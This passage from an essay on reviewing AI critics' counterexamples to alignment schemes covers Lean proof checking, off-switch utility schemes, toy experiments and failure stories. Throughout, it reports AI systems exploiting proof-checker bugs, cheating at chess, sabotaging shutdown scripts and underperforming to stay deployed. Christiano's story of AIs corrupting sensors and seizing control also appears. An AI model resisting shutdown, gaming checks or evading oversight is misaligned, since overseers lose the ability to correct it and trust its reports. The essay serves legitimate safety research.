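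A formal statement is harder to check for an alignment scheme than for a famous conjecture. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) started, the mathematician Timothy Chow says that people can agree on one trusted formal statement of a well-known conjecture and reuse it. For an arbitrary theorem in someone's preprint, he says, an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the written one, even with an honest and helpful author. A new alignment scheme is more like the preprint theorem, and Mathlib has no definitions of honesty or shutdown to build on. Unless the scheme's proposers write the formal statement before the critic starts work, the reviewer has to check the critic's version.

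### From compiling the code to trusting the kernel

Compiling the code is usually routine, but it can be difficult for large proofs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could delete his files, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and he could compile it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

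Lean code can compile without proving the statement. People can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalls that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. A bug in an old version of Lean had silently inserted "sorry" where a proof search failed, and the system had come to exploit it. Listing the axioms that the proofs used would have revealed this.

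Reviewers can use Lean's *Comparator* to check a formally stated counterexample. The reviewer supplies a file with the trusted statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the critic supplies a file with the proof. Comparator confirms that both files contain the same statement with the same definitions and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and it runs the proof through the kernel again. It can't check whether the trusted statement is the right one.

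The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". Lean accepted it, although it was not a valid proof. Lean lets users define new types in terms of other types, and de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in certain nested definitions the kernel lost track of a parameter before checking it, so it could accept an ill-formed expression. The code could use that expression to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

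A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, had also accepted the disproof. It did not share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and the proof was built to exploit both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had read the report of the nanoda bug. According to the Lean release notes (2026), the kernel bug could also defeat comparator.

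How much a second checker helps is disputed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had passed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This counts against Paulson's view, although the mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not in a proof anyone had relied on. Later Lean release notes describe another bug, for which nanoda also accepted the bogus proof.

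These bugs are unlikely to affect an honest proof, because triggering them takes unusual code. But an AI critic rewarded when Lean accepts a proof has a reason to write such code. A reviewer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for the witness. Someone who claims to have refuted the Collatz conjecture should be able to name a starting number or explain why the proof doesn't provide one. If an alignment counterexample has only a few states and actions, the reviewer can recalculate the failure by hand, without relying on the kernel.

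### When the explanation and the proof differ

AI critics will often send a written explanation along with the Lean proof, but Lean checks only the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and wrote a wrong proof of it that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, whereas the original expression gives 1. They then asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean code that compiles. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was still wrong.

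Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They argue that the Lean code establishes the final theorem but doesn't check the paper's own argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

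An error in the critic's explanation hardly matters to a reviewer who only wants to know whether a scheme's claim is false. But the proposers will probably want to repair the scheme, and they will use the explanation to decide what to repair. If the critic blames the wrong assumption, they may spend months strengthening a part that was never at fault, even though the Lean proof that the scheme fails is correct.

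Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, but a competent person can still resolve the ambiguities in a one-page alignment claim, or ask its author.

### A formal failure in an off-switch scheme

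Alignment researchers were writing formal counterexamples long before AI systems could help. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would make an AI agent shut down when someone pressed a button, but give the agent no reason to cause or prevent the press. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

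One proposal, utility indifference, pays the agent compensation when someone presses the button. The agent acts first, then learns whether the button has been pressed, and then acts again. Let p be the probability of a press after a given first action. Let N be the agent's expected score for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and S its expected score for shutting down if somebody does. The compensation is N − S, so the expected total is

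(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The probability p no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely. It seems to have no reason to touch the button.

But N is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are. For example, an agent in a factory might make 10 units on a good day and 2 on a bad day, with the two equally common. If presses are unrelated to the kind of day, N is 6. If the agent rigs the button so that it is pressed on every bad day, only good days go without a press, and N is 10. An agent that maximises its score will therefore arrange its own shutdown half the time.

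The proposers could repair this by changing the compensation so that, when someone presses the button, the agent gets what it would have made that same day without the press. Rigging the button then yields 10 on good days and 2 on bad days, an average of 6, so the agent no longer gains by rigging it. But the scheme still has a problem if the agent can strip the wiring out of the button and use the copper to make one extra unit a day.

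| First action | Good day | Bad day | When the button is pressed | Score, original scheme | Score, repaired scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 2 | One day in ten, at random | 6 | 6 |
| Rig the button | 10 | 2 | Every bad day | 10 | 6 |
| Strip the wiring | 11 | 3 | Never | 7 | 7 |

The daily figures are the agent's output if nobody presses the button. Under the repaired scheme, the agent is indifferent to being shut down but places no value on a working button, so it strips the wiring and destroys the button for even one extra unit of output. The numbers are illustrative, but Soares and colleagues were concerned with both kinds of problem, and they required the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour as well as obey the button.

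Lean could verify the equation for every p, N and S, and a ten-line program could calculate the scores and pick the best action in each column. These checks would settle whether the failure follows from the case as described, the third of the four conditions.

The reviewer has to judge the other three. Whether the case has the right target depends on which compensation the proposers meant, because the rigged button refutes the original scheme but not the repaired one. The assumptions are also open to argument. The proposers may have assumed that the agent can't reach the wiring, or that nothing it does can affect who presses the button and when. Either assumption would rule out the corresponding row of the table as a counterexample.

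Whether stripping the wiring counts as a failure depends on what the scheme's designers claimed. The last row refutes the claim that the agent will leave its off switch working. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the agent gains nothing from preventing a press as such, because the agent stripped the wiring to get the copper. Lean can check a proof about either claim, but not which claim the designers made.

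### The link to real systems

Even if every number in that table is correct, the result may not apply to a real AI system. A trained neural network has no line of code that contains its utility function, and it may not maximise anything consistently. Formalising the scheme therefore seems to move the difficulty to showing that "score", "press" and "shut down" in the mathematics correspond to the things people care about. The reviewer still relies on an informal argument for that, and people are easily persuaded by informal arguments with hidden flaws.

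This objection is stronger against a proof that a scheme is safe than against a counterexample. A safety proof helps only if the mathematics captures everything that could go wrong in the real system. A counterexample needs much less when the proposers themselves stated the scheme mathematically. If they trust utility indifference because it gives the agent no incentive to touch the button, the factory removes that reason, whether or not real systems resemble the model. They can still argue that a real network would behave better than the idealised agent, but they then need evidence about real networks, because the equation no longer supports them.

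The reply doesn't cover a scheme that its proposers described only in words. The critic then has to choose the mathematics, and may choose a version that is easy to refute. A reviewer who can't decide whether the critic's model is fair can still show it to the proposers and ask which assumption they reject. In the factory example, the proposers might say that no system trained by their method would ever think of stripping the wiring. The way to test that claim is to train such a system and watch what it does.

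## Checking a simulated toy demonstration

An AI critic's toy demonstration consists of a program that trains or runs an agent, the environment the agent runs in, and a result. The reviewer can rerun all of this, but working out what caused the failure is harder.

An invented scheme trains a warehouse robot by taking away points whenever it touches its off switch. The proposers claim that a robot trained this way will leave the switch usable. The critic replies with a small grid world with a robot, some parcels, a crate and a switch set into the floor. In 7 of 20 training runs, the robot learns to push the crate onto the switch, so that nobody can press it. In 20 runs without the penalty, this happens once. The critic explains that the floor is slippery, so the robot sometimes slides onto the switch and loses points, and covering the switch prevents that.

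### The checks in order

The reviewer starts by rerunning the code with the critic's random seeds, the numbers that determine every random choice in a run. The same 7 runs should fail, allowing for small differences between computers. If they don't, the critic may have invented the result or left out part of the code. The reviewer then runs the code with new seeds to see whether the failure was a fluke. Both steps test the third condition for a valid counterexample, that the failure follows from the case as the critic describes it.

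The 20 runs without the penalty are a control, and the reviewer should repeat them too, changing nothing except the penalty. Without them, nobody could tell whether a robot covered the switch because of the penalty or because it was pushing crates around at random. If robots cover the switch equally often in both groups, the penalty neither causes nor prevents the failure. That result still refutes proposers who promised a usable switch, but it doesn't support a critic who says that the penalty backfires. The control therefore also tests the third condition.

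To test the explanation, the reviewer removes only the claimed cause, by drying the floor and keeping the penalty. If the robots stop covering the switch, the critic's explanation gains support. If they keep covering it, the failure is real but doesn't happen the way the critic described, and proposers who believed the explanation would waste time on non-slip flooring.

The critic may also have written the failure in by hand, which would break the third condition too. The reviewer checks for this in the code that sets the reward, the starting positions and the robot's possible moves. If the only route to the parcels pushes the crate over the switch, or the code rewards the robot for moving crates, the penalty contributed little to the result. A contrived environment is acceptable, since a counterexample doesn't have to be likely. But if the critic claims that training produced the behaviour,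 it can't have been written in by hand. Roger and colleagues could write their vault tampering by hand because they were testing whether models detect tampering, not whether they invent it.

Checking the fourth condition, that the outcome counts as a failure, involves reading the line of code that labels a run as one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a study in which AI models played chess against a much stronger program and sometimes cheated by rewriting the board. OpenAI's o3 attempted this in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might simply be poor play.

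Finally, the reviewer compares the code with the scheme as its proposers stated it, to check the first two conditions, that the critic has the right target and that the assumptions hold. The code should use the penalty size and training length that the proposers specified. If they assumed that nothing movable can reach the switch, the crate violates that assumption. The reviewer can make this comparison without running the code, so it makes sense to do it first when time is short.

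### Seven failures in twenty runs

If the penalty made no difference, any 8 of the 40 runs were equally likely to be the ones that failed. There are 76,904,685 ways to choose 8 runs out of 40, and in 1,676,370 of them at least 7 of the 8 are runs with the penalty. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is therefore about 0.022. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, because it counts only results in which the runs with the penalty fail more often.

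That is fairly strong evidence if the critic ran a single experiment. But an AI critic can easily try 50 combinations of grid size, slipperiness and training time, and report the one with the worst result. Suppose that the penalty makes no difference in any of them and that each produces 8 failures in 40 runs. The chance that at least one looks as bad as the reported setting is

1 − (1 − 0.022)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67

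So the critic would get such a result by chance alone about two times in three. The chance is lower if the number of failures varies between settings. For example, it is about 37% if every run has a one-in-five chance of failing, which is still far more than 2%.

The reviewer can ask how many settings the critic tried, but doesn't need to trust the answer. The reviewer can instead rerun the reported setting with new seeds and a new control group, which gives a result the critic couldn't have selected. If the original result was luck, the two groups will probably now fail about equally often. Twenty runs per group may be too few. If the true failure rates are 35% and 5%, a repeat of that size would miss the difference about three times in ten at the usual 5% significance threshold. Toy runs often take so little compute that the reviewer can do a hundred. The reviewer should fix the number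 in advance, because repeating the experiment until it works would again select for a lucky result.

All this matters if the critic claims that the penalty makes robots cover the switch more often. If the proposers claimed that a robot trained with the penalty would never cover the switch, one valid failing run refutes that claim, and the reviewer only has to replay the run and check that it meets the assumptions. The critic may try 50 settings to find that run, because the critic's job is to look everywhere for a failure.

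Such a run shows that the scheme can fail, but to show that it usually fails, the critic would need failure rates from the settings where people would use it. Even in the reported setting, 7 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 15% to 59%, and the critic may have picked that setting because the scheme failed so often there.

### Flaws in the design of an experiment

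More runs can't fix a badly designed experiment, and the flaw may be only a few words long. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such flaws. They had an AI model describe experiments from 981 prominent machine learning papers as short proposals, then plan a flaw for each proposal and edit it into a copy. Automated checks tested whether the edit changed the experiment, whether a reader could detect the flaw without seeing the paper, and whether odd wording gave it away. They then removed the pairs of original and flawed proposals that were easy for a group of models, which left 1,858 pairs. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or about 20 words in a typical proposal of about 1,050.

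They sorted the flaws into eight types. The table applies six of them to the robot.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | How it might look in the robot demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the factor under test | Robots with the penalty also train for half as long |
| Blocked mechanism | The set-up removes the situation in which the mechanism would matter | The switch is in a corner that the robot never passes |
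| Measurement mismatch | The measure doesn't fit the claim | The code counts crates moved, not switches covered |
| Unfair comparison | One side gets an advantage | The critic tunes the training only for robots without the penalty |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The conditions of a theorem don't hold | The critic relies on a guarantee about fully trained robots but stops training early |
| Data leakage | The experiment uses information it shouldn't have | The critic chooses a setting using the same runs that it reports |

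Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the flaws and data leakage 2.8%.

Ebadian and colleagues recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to check whether the planted flaws were real in 210 pairs of designs. Each validator first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and important. The validators accepted 166 of the 210 pairs. The sample contained too many of the hardest pairs, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

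Only one person reviewed each pair, so we can't tell how often validators would agree with one another. Their blind choices are a partial substitute. Validators chose the original in 123 cases (59%), the tampered version in 73 and neither in 14, although the interface highlighted every difference between the two texts. They went on to accept the flaw 93% of the time when they had chosen the original, and 63% of the time when they had chosen the tampered version. In the latter cases, the explanation may have shown them something they had missed, or it may merely have persuaded them. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the 59% as a measure of human ability, because the sample favoured pairs that defeated the best models. The figure still suggests that reviewers shouldn't expect to catch every design flaw by reading.

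Models also make mistakes here. Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored each design separately, it rated the original higher for only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Reviewers usually face this harder task, because an AI critic doesn't send a sound version of its experiment for comparison. Models often preferred a flawed design because it was more detailed or followed common practice, even when the added detail was the flaw. Two of the models did much better on a set of difficult pairs when told that one design had a flaw and what type it was. A list of flaw types might help human reviewers too, but Ebadian and colleagues didn't test that.

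### Sushi and coins

Researchers built toy counterexamples by hand well before AI critics could. One scheme to prevent an agent from doing needless damage penalises it for moving the world away from its starting state. At each step the agent receives r − βd, where r is the task reward, d is the distance from the starting state, and β is the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) designed a grid world in which this scheme fails. The agent must walk to a goal while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps either way, so even a small penalty can lead it to take the sushi.

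On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the sushi, agents with two versions of this penalty averaged 0 over 20 seeds. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8, so the scheme made behaviour worse. Krakovna and colleagues then removed the cause by measuring d from the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The interference stopped, and scores rose almost to 1. They reported the best result from eight values of β for each penalty, which favoured the scheme.

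A third version of the penalty caused no interference because it depended only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state. The belt made that impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalties based on the starting state work well where the agent is the only source of change. The sushi example doesn't refute a proposal that assumes this, but it shows how much the assumption excludes.

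In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that an agent trained successfully with the right reward will keep pursuing what the reward was for. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end.

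An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they weren't ignoring it entirely. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, which supports the explanation that the agents had no way to tell the coin from the end of the level.

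Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were heading for. An agent that ran to the end might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there, as expected if it had learned to move right.

Other researchers have retrained agents and seen the same failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports it, and also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the failure too, along with a training method that avoids it. Agents trained with that method also practised in the changed levels, though without reward, which gave them an advantage over the agents that failed.

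### What misbehaviour by a language model shows

With large language models, people often agree that something went wrong but disagree about why. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Funding for the ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace found from recordings of his chimpanzee Nim that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research is repeating such mistakes by relying on anecdotes, omitting controls and using elaborate scenarios that steer models towards bad behaviour.

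In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest retelling alarming scenarios with harmless content. A model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better may waver between them. If so, wavering between finishing a task and shutting down may be no more sinister.

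They also argue that perfect behaviour is a poor baseline, because random variation produces some lapses anyway. That is right when measuring how inclined a model is to scheme. But if a developer claims that a model never does something, one lapse refutes the claim.

The longest argument of this kind is about shutdown. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

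| Version of the test | Share of 1,000 runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a threat to wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

A model that tried to save its answers before shutting down did not count as complying, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. Google DeepMind concludes that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Its clearer instructions also worked in all 500 runs with each of two OpenAI models. However, 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording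 would work everywhere.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording and position of the instruction both mattered a great deal. Google DeepMind had already found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the prompts Google DeepMind wrote, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test.

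The two groups' measurements are largely consistent, so the dispute is mostly about interpretation. One reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing exactly what safety researchers worry about, because shutdown gets in the way of almost any task. Clear instructions may override that reasoning, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action it might lead to. Another commenter replied that trying to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the test is no evidence of such a tendency.

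A reviewer can partly settle this by going back to the claim under attack. If a scheme's proposers say their models always allow a shutdown when told to, results like those of Schlatter and colleagues would refute that claim whatever the models' motives. A critic who says the scheme gives models a will to survive needs to show a failure that persists once the instructions no longer conflict.

It can be difficult to remove one possible cause of a model's behaviour without affecting others. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, studied a test in which a model reads that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. After edits to make the user's intent clearer, the rate of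 low scores fell to 4.2%, and they conclude that confusion explained the behaviour. But the edits also made the file longer and moved the warning about deployment to a changelog at the bottom, with a note that models wouldn't see it. A model that did care about being deployed might have paid less attention to the warning as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, has since tried to separate causes. Its *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 environments. Researchers switched 12 features of each environment on and off at random, independently of one another. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as whether humans were monitoring it or had different aims. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions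 to behave.

Strategic features explained about half of the changes in behaviour. The institute concedes that this share depends on which features it chose, but the result makes it harder to dismiss all such failures as confusion. A conflict between the model's goals and the humans' made forbidden actions roughly 1.5 times as common. The experiment can't show whether models act against people to protect their goals or whether the conflict just draws their attention to the opportunity. The institute thinks telling these apart will require better models of how AI systems make decisions.

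## Checking a narrative failure story

Experiments on today's models can't settle how systems with much greater capabilities would behave. Critics mostly describe such systems in failure stories, which a reviewer can't check by rerunning a program or repeating a calculation. The reviewer can still break a story into separate claims and ask what supports each one.

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a good story to check because it is detailed and Christiano is open about its weak points. In the story, AI systems come to run factories, finance and defence, and people can no longer follow what the systems are doing, so they judge them by results alone. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising any system whose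 results later turn out to be false, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for a while, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have. Eventually the systems corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The people in the story follow an alignment scheme, although Christiano doesn't call it one. They reward AI systems for measured results, penalise any deception they find, and keep improving the measurements. In effect, they claim that systems trained this way will stay safe however capable they become.

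### Seven claims and the one that matters most

The story contains seven claims. A deduction follows from other claims, and people could test an empirical claim by observation or experiment. A judgement rests on someone's sense of how people, institutions or technology would develop.

| | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-run industry becomes so complex that people can judge it only by results | Empirical claim |
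| 2 | Systems trained on results sometimes cheat | Empirical claim |
| 3 | Penalties for discovered cheating teach systems to prevent reports of trouble | Empirical claim |
| 4 | For such a system, harm that nobody ever detects costs nothing | Deduction |
| 5 | No country slows down, because it would fall behind militarily | Judgement |
| 6 | People can't improve their sensors as fast as the machines find ways around them | Judgement |
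| 7 | Once the machines can take over the sensors undetected, they do | Deduction from 3, 4 and 6 |

Some of these labels are debatable. People could test claim 5 by watching what governments do, but the answer would come too late to help anyone choose a scheme.

Claim 2 already has evidence, since some of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cheated. A toy demonstration could test claim 3 by penalising only the cheating a monitor catches and then looking for cheating it misses.

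A reviewer can check claim 4 with a little algebra. Suppose a harmful plan gives a system a gain of g, people detect the plan with probability q, and the penalty for detection is F. On average, the plan benefits the system if g > qF. If the penalty is a thousand times the gain, the plan benefits the system only when the chance of detection is below one in a thousand. But if q is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter the system. More sensors raise q and more capable machines lower it, so the outcome depends on which effect grows faster.

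The reviewer can find the claim on which the rest depends by denying each one in turn and checking whether the ending still follows. Christiano offers two substitutes for claim 3. A system might care only about the data that reaches some copy of itself, or it might behave well in training to gain power later. He thinks both lead to similar endings, usually sooner. If claim 5 is false and countries slow down, people gain time, but that helps only if they use it to improve their sensors. The rest depends on claim 6, because nothing else in the story can replace it. If claim 6 is false, people close each gap before the machines can exploit it, and the takeover never becomes possible.

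Christiano argues that people can use their existing sensors to design new ones, but that all of these still optimise something people already measure. To go further, somebody has to anticipate a new kind of trouble by thinking about it, and tell real warnings from bogus ones. In the story, people train AI watchdogs to find frightening possibilities, and the watchdogs always find some. One type of AI auditor always reports no problem, while another always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. People grow numb to the warnings, which could also happen to anyone who keeps asking an AI critic for failure stories.

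How convincing this is depends on how fast the transition happens. Christiano guesses that it will take between 3 and 30 years. He sets the story near the 3-year end, which he says feels a bit fast, and he thinks a much slower transition would be significantly less scary. He also leaves out alignment research, although he expects a huge amount of it at that stage, much of it done by AI assistants. That research is the most obvious thing that could make claim 6 false.

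### Whether the story fits the scheme

A sound story may still reveal little about the scheme under review. One test is to substitute a different scheme and see which claims still hold. Claim 5 would hold for any scheme, because military competition puts pressure on all of them. Claim 4 depends on this scheme penalising only the harm people detect. If a scheme let systems carry out only plans that people understood in advance, the critic would need another argument, perhaps that countries with such a rule would lose to countries without it.

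Applying the story to a familiar case also helps. Companies face penalties only for fraud that somebody detects, yet auditing hasn't collapsed. Claims 2 and 4 therefore can't produce a disaster by themselves, and whatever makes the AI story end differently has to come from claims 1 and 6.

A story that counts equally against every scheme may still be true, but it gives developers no reason to switch from one scheme to another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how various safety techniques could fail, and tentatively concludes that many of them share failure modes, although they also differ notably. Christiano would even consider it a kind of success to combine his stories into an explanation of why alignment is impossible.

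The critic may also have ignored a safeguard. The people in Christiano's story question their AI auditors but can't make them answer honestly. If a critic told the same story against a scheme that trains an honest reporter, the proposers could reply that the reporter would reveal the tampering. The critic would then have to explain why the reporter fails too, as Christiano and colleagues did for the vault.

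Finally, the reviewer can write a rival story that starts from the same situation and ends well. In it, claims 1 to 5 still hold, but AI assistants become good at turning vague warnings into something people can check. One assistant warns that a factory is making weapon parts and shows engineers where to look. The engineers take a machine apart and confirm the warning, and regulators start monitoring that type of part. In Christiano's version, people also take a factory apart, but find only robots and components they can't understand. The two stories diverge at claim 6. A reviewer who can't say why one is more believable than the other has learned only that failure is possible, not that it is likely.

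### Possible or probable

ARC's game uses worst-case reasoning, so a coherent and possible story is enough to refute a scheme. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano says he regards a story as "plausible until proven implausible". The reviewer then mainly looks for contradictions by asking for more and more detail.

Christiano found a contradiction in one of his own failure stories. The scheme in the story searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the AI's data. The AI makes its own predictions by simulating the world at the level of atoms. Any model that predicts as well must include all the atoms, and the search doesn't reward adding the larger things that people care about. But the AI's computer is part of the world, and it can't run a detailed simulation that includes itself. Christiano repaired the story by having the AI use a coarser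 model, which it could run. That model's concepts might still be alien to people, and the scheme would then fail in much the same way. A reviewer who finds a contradiction should therefore ask whether the critic can remove it and still show how the scheme fails.

Some people set a stricter standard than others. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested a scale of strictness. Some developers would be satisfied if failure did not seem the most likely outcome. Others would be satisfied only if they could not think of any plausible failure, or of any failure that is logically and physically possible. The strictest would also want a written argument for safety in which every premise is concrete and very likely to be true. Christiano saw little difference between ruling out plausible failures and ruling out possible ones. He was content for the best remaining failure story to become less plausible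 over time.

If the proposers claim only that their scheme will probably work, the reviewer has to judge how likely the story is. Every step must happen for the story to come true, so it can be improbable even when each step looks likely. For example, ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of all happening.

Christiano places his own story, which he doesn't offer as a forecast, at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of three scales: how hard alignment is, how competently society responds, and how bad the outcome is. These aren't independent, because a harder alignment problem makes a bad outcome more likely. If they were, the chance of a world at least that extreme on all three would be between 0.1³ and 0.2³, or 0.1% to 0.8%.

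Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is the probability of a claim given that the earlier claims are true. Suppose a reviewer thinks that claim 1 and claim 6 are each 50% likely. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true. But people who can't understand AI-built factories will probably also struggle to understand AI-built sensors. If claim 6 is 90% likely when claim 1 is true, the chance of both is 45%.

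Dependence matters for safeguards too. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would fail together one time in a thousand if they were independent, but as often as one time in ten if the same weakness defeats all three. This is why *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* treats shared failure modes as a crucial question.

The product also covers only one route to the bad ending. Christiano describes several variations on his story, including some in which society copes worse and AI fraud causes a collapse much earlier. If twenty independent stories each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. But if all twenty depend on people being unable to recognise a real warning, their outcomes may be strongly correlated, and the total could be little more than 5%.

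### Why detail makes a story convincing

People seldom do this arithmetic, and extra detail can raise their estimates when it should lower them. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer, even though it can't be the more likely one.

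Their experiments on forecasting are closer to failure stories. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

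People tended to give an outcome a higher probability when they were told of a cause that explained it, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. A good failure story often supplies such causes. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. So a failure story is better suited to worst-case reasoning than to forecasting.

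The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but the experiments don't show which group was wrong. The people who read about the earthquake may have overestimated the danger, or the others may have forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods. Similarly, a reviewer who becomes more worried after reading a failure story may be making a mistake or may have learned something.

Psychologists later disputed what the Linda result shows. Ralph Hertwig argued that "and" is ambiguous, since "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues. He and Kahneman tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and feminists, using several wordings. In one experiment the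 conjunction effect vanished with Hertwig's clearer wordings, as he had predicted. It came back when participants were also asked about other occupations and activities. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what this meant.

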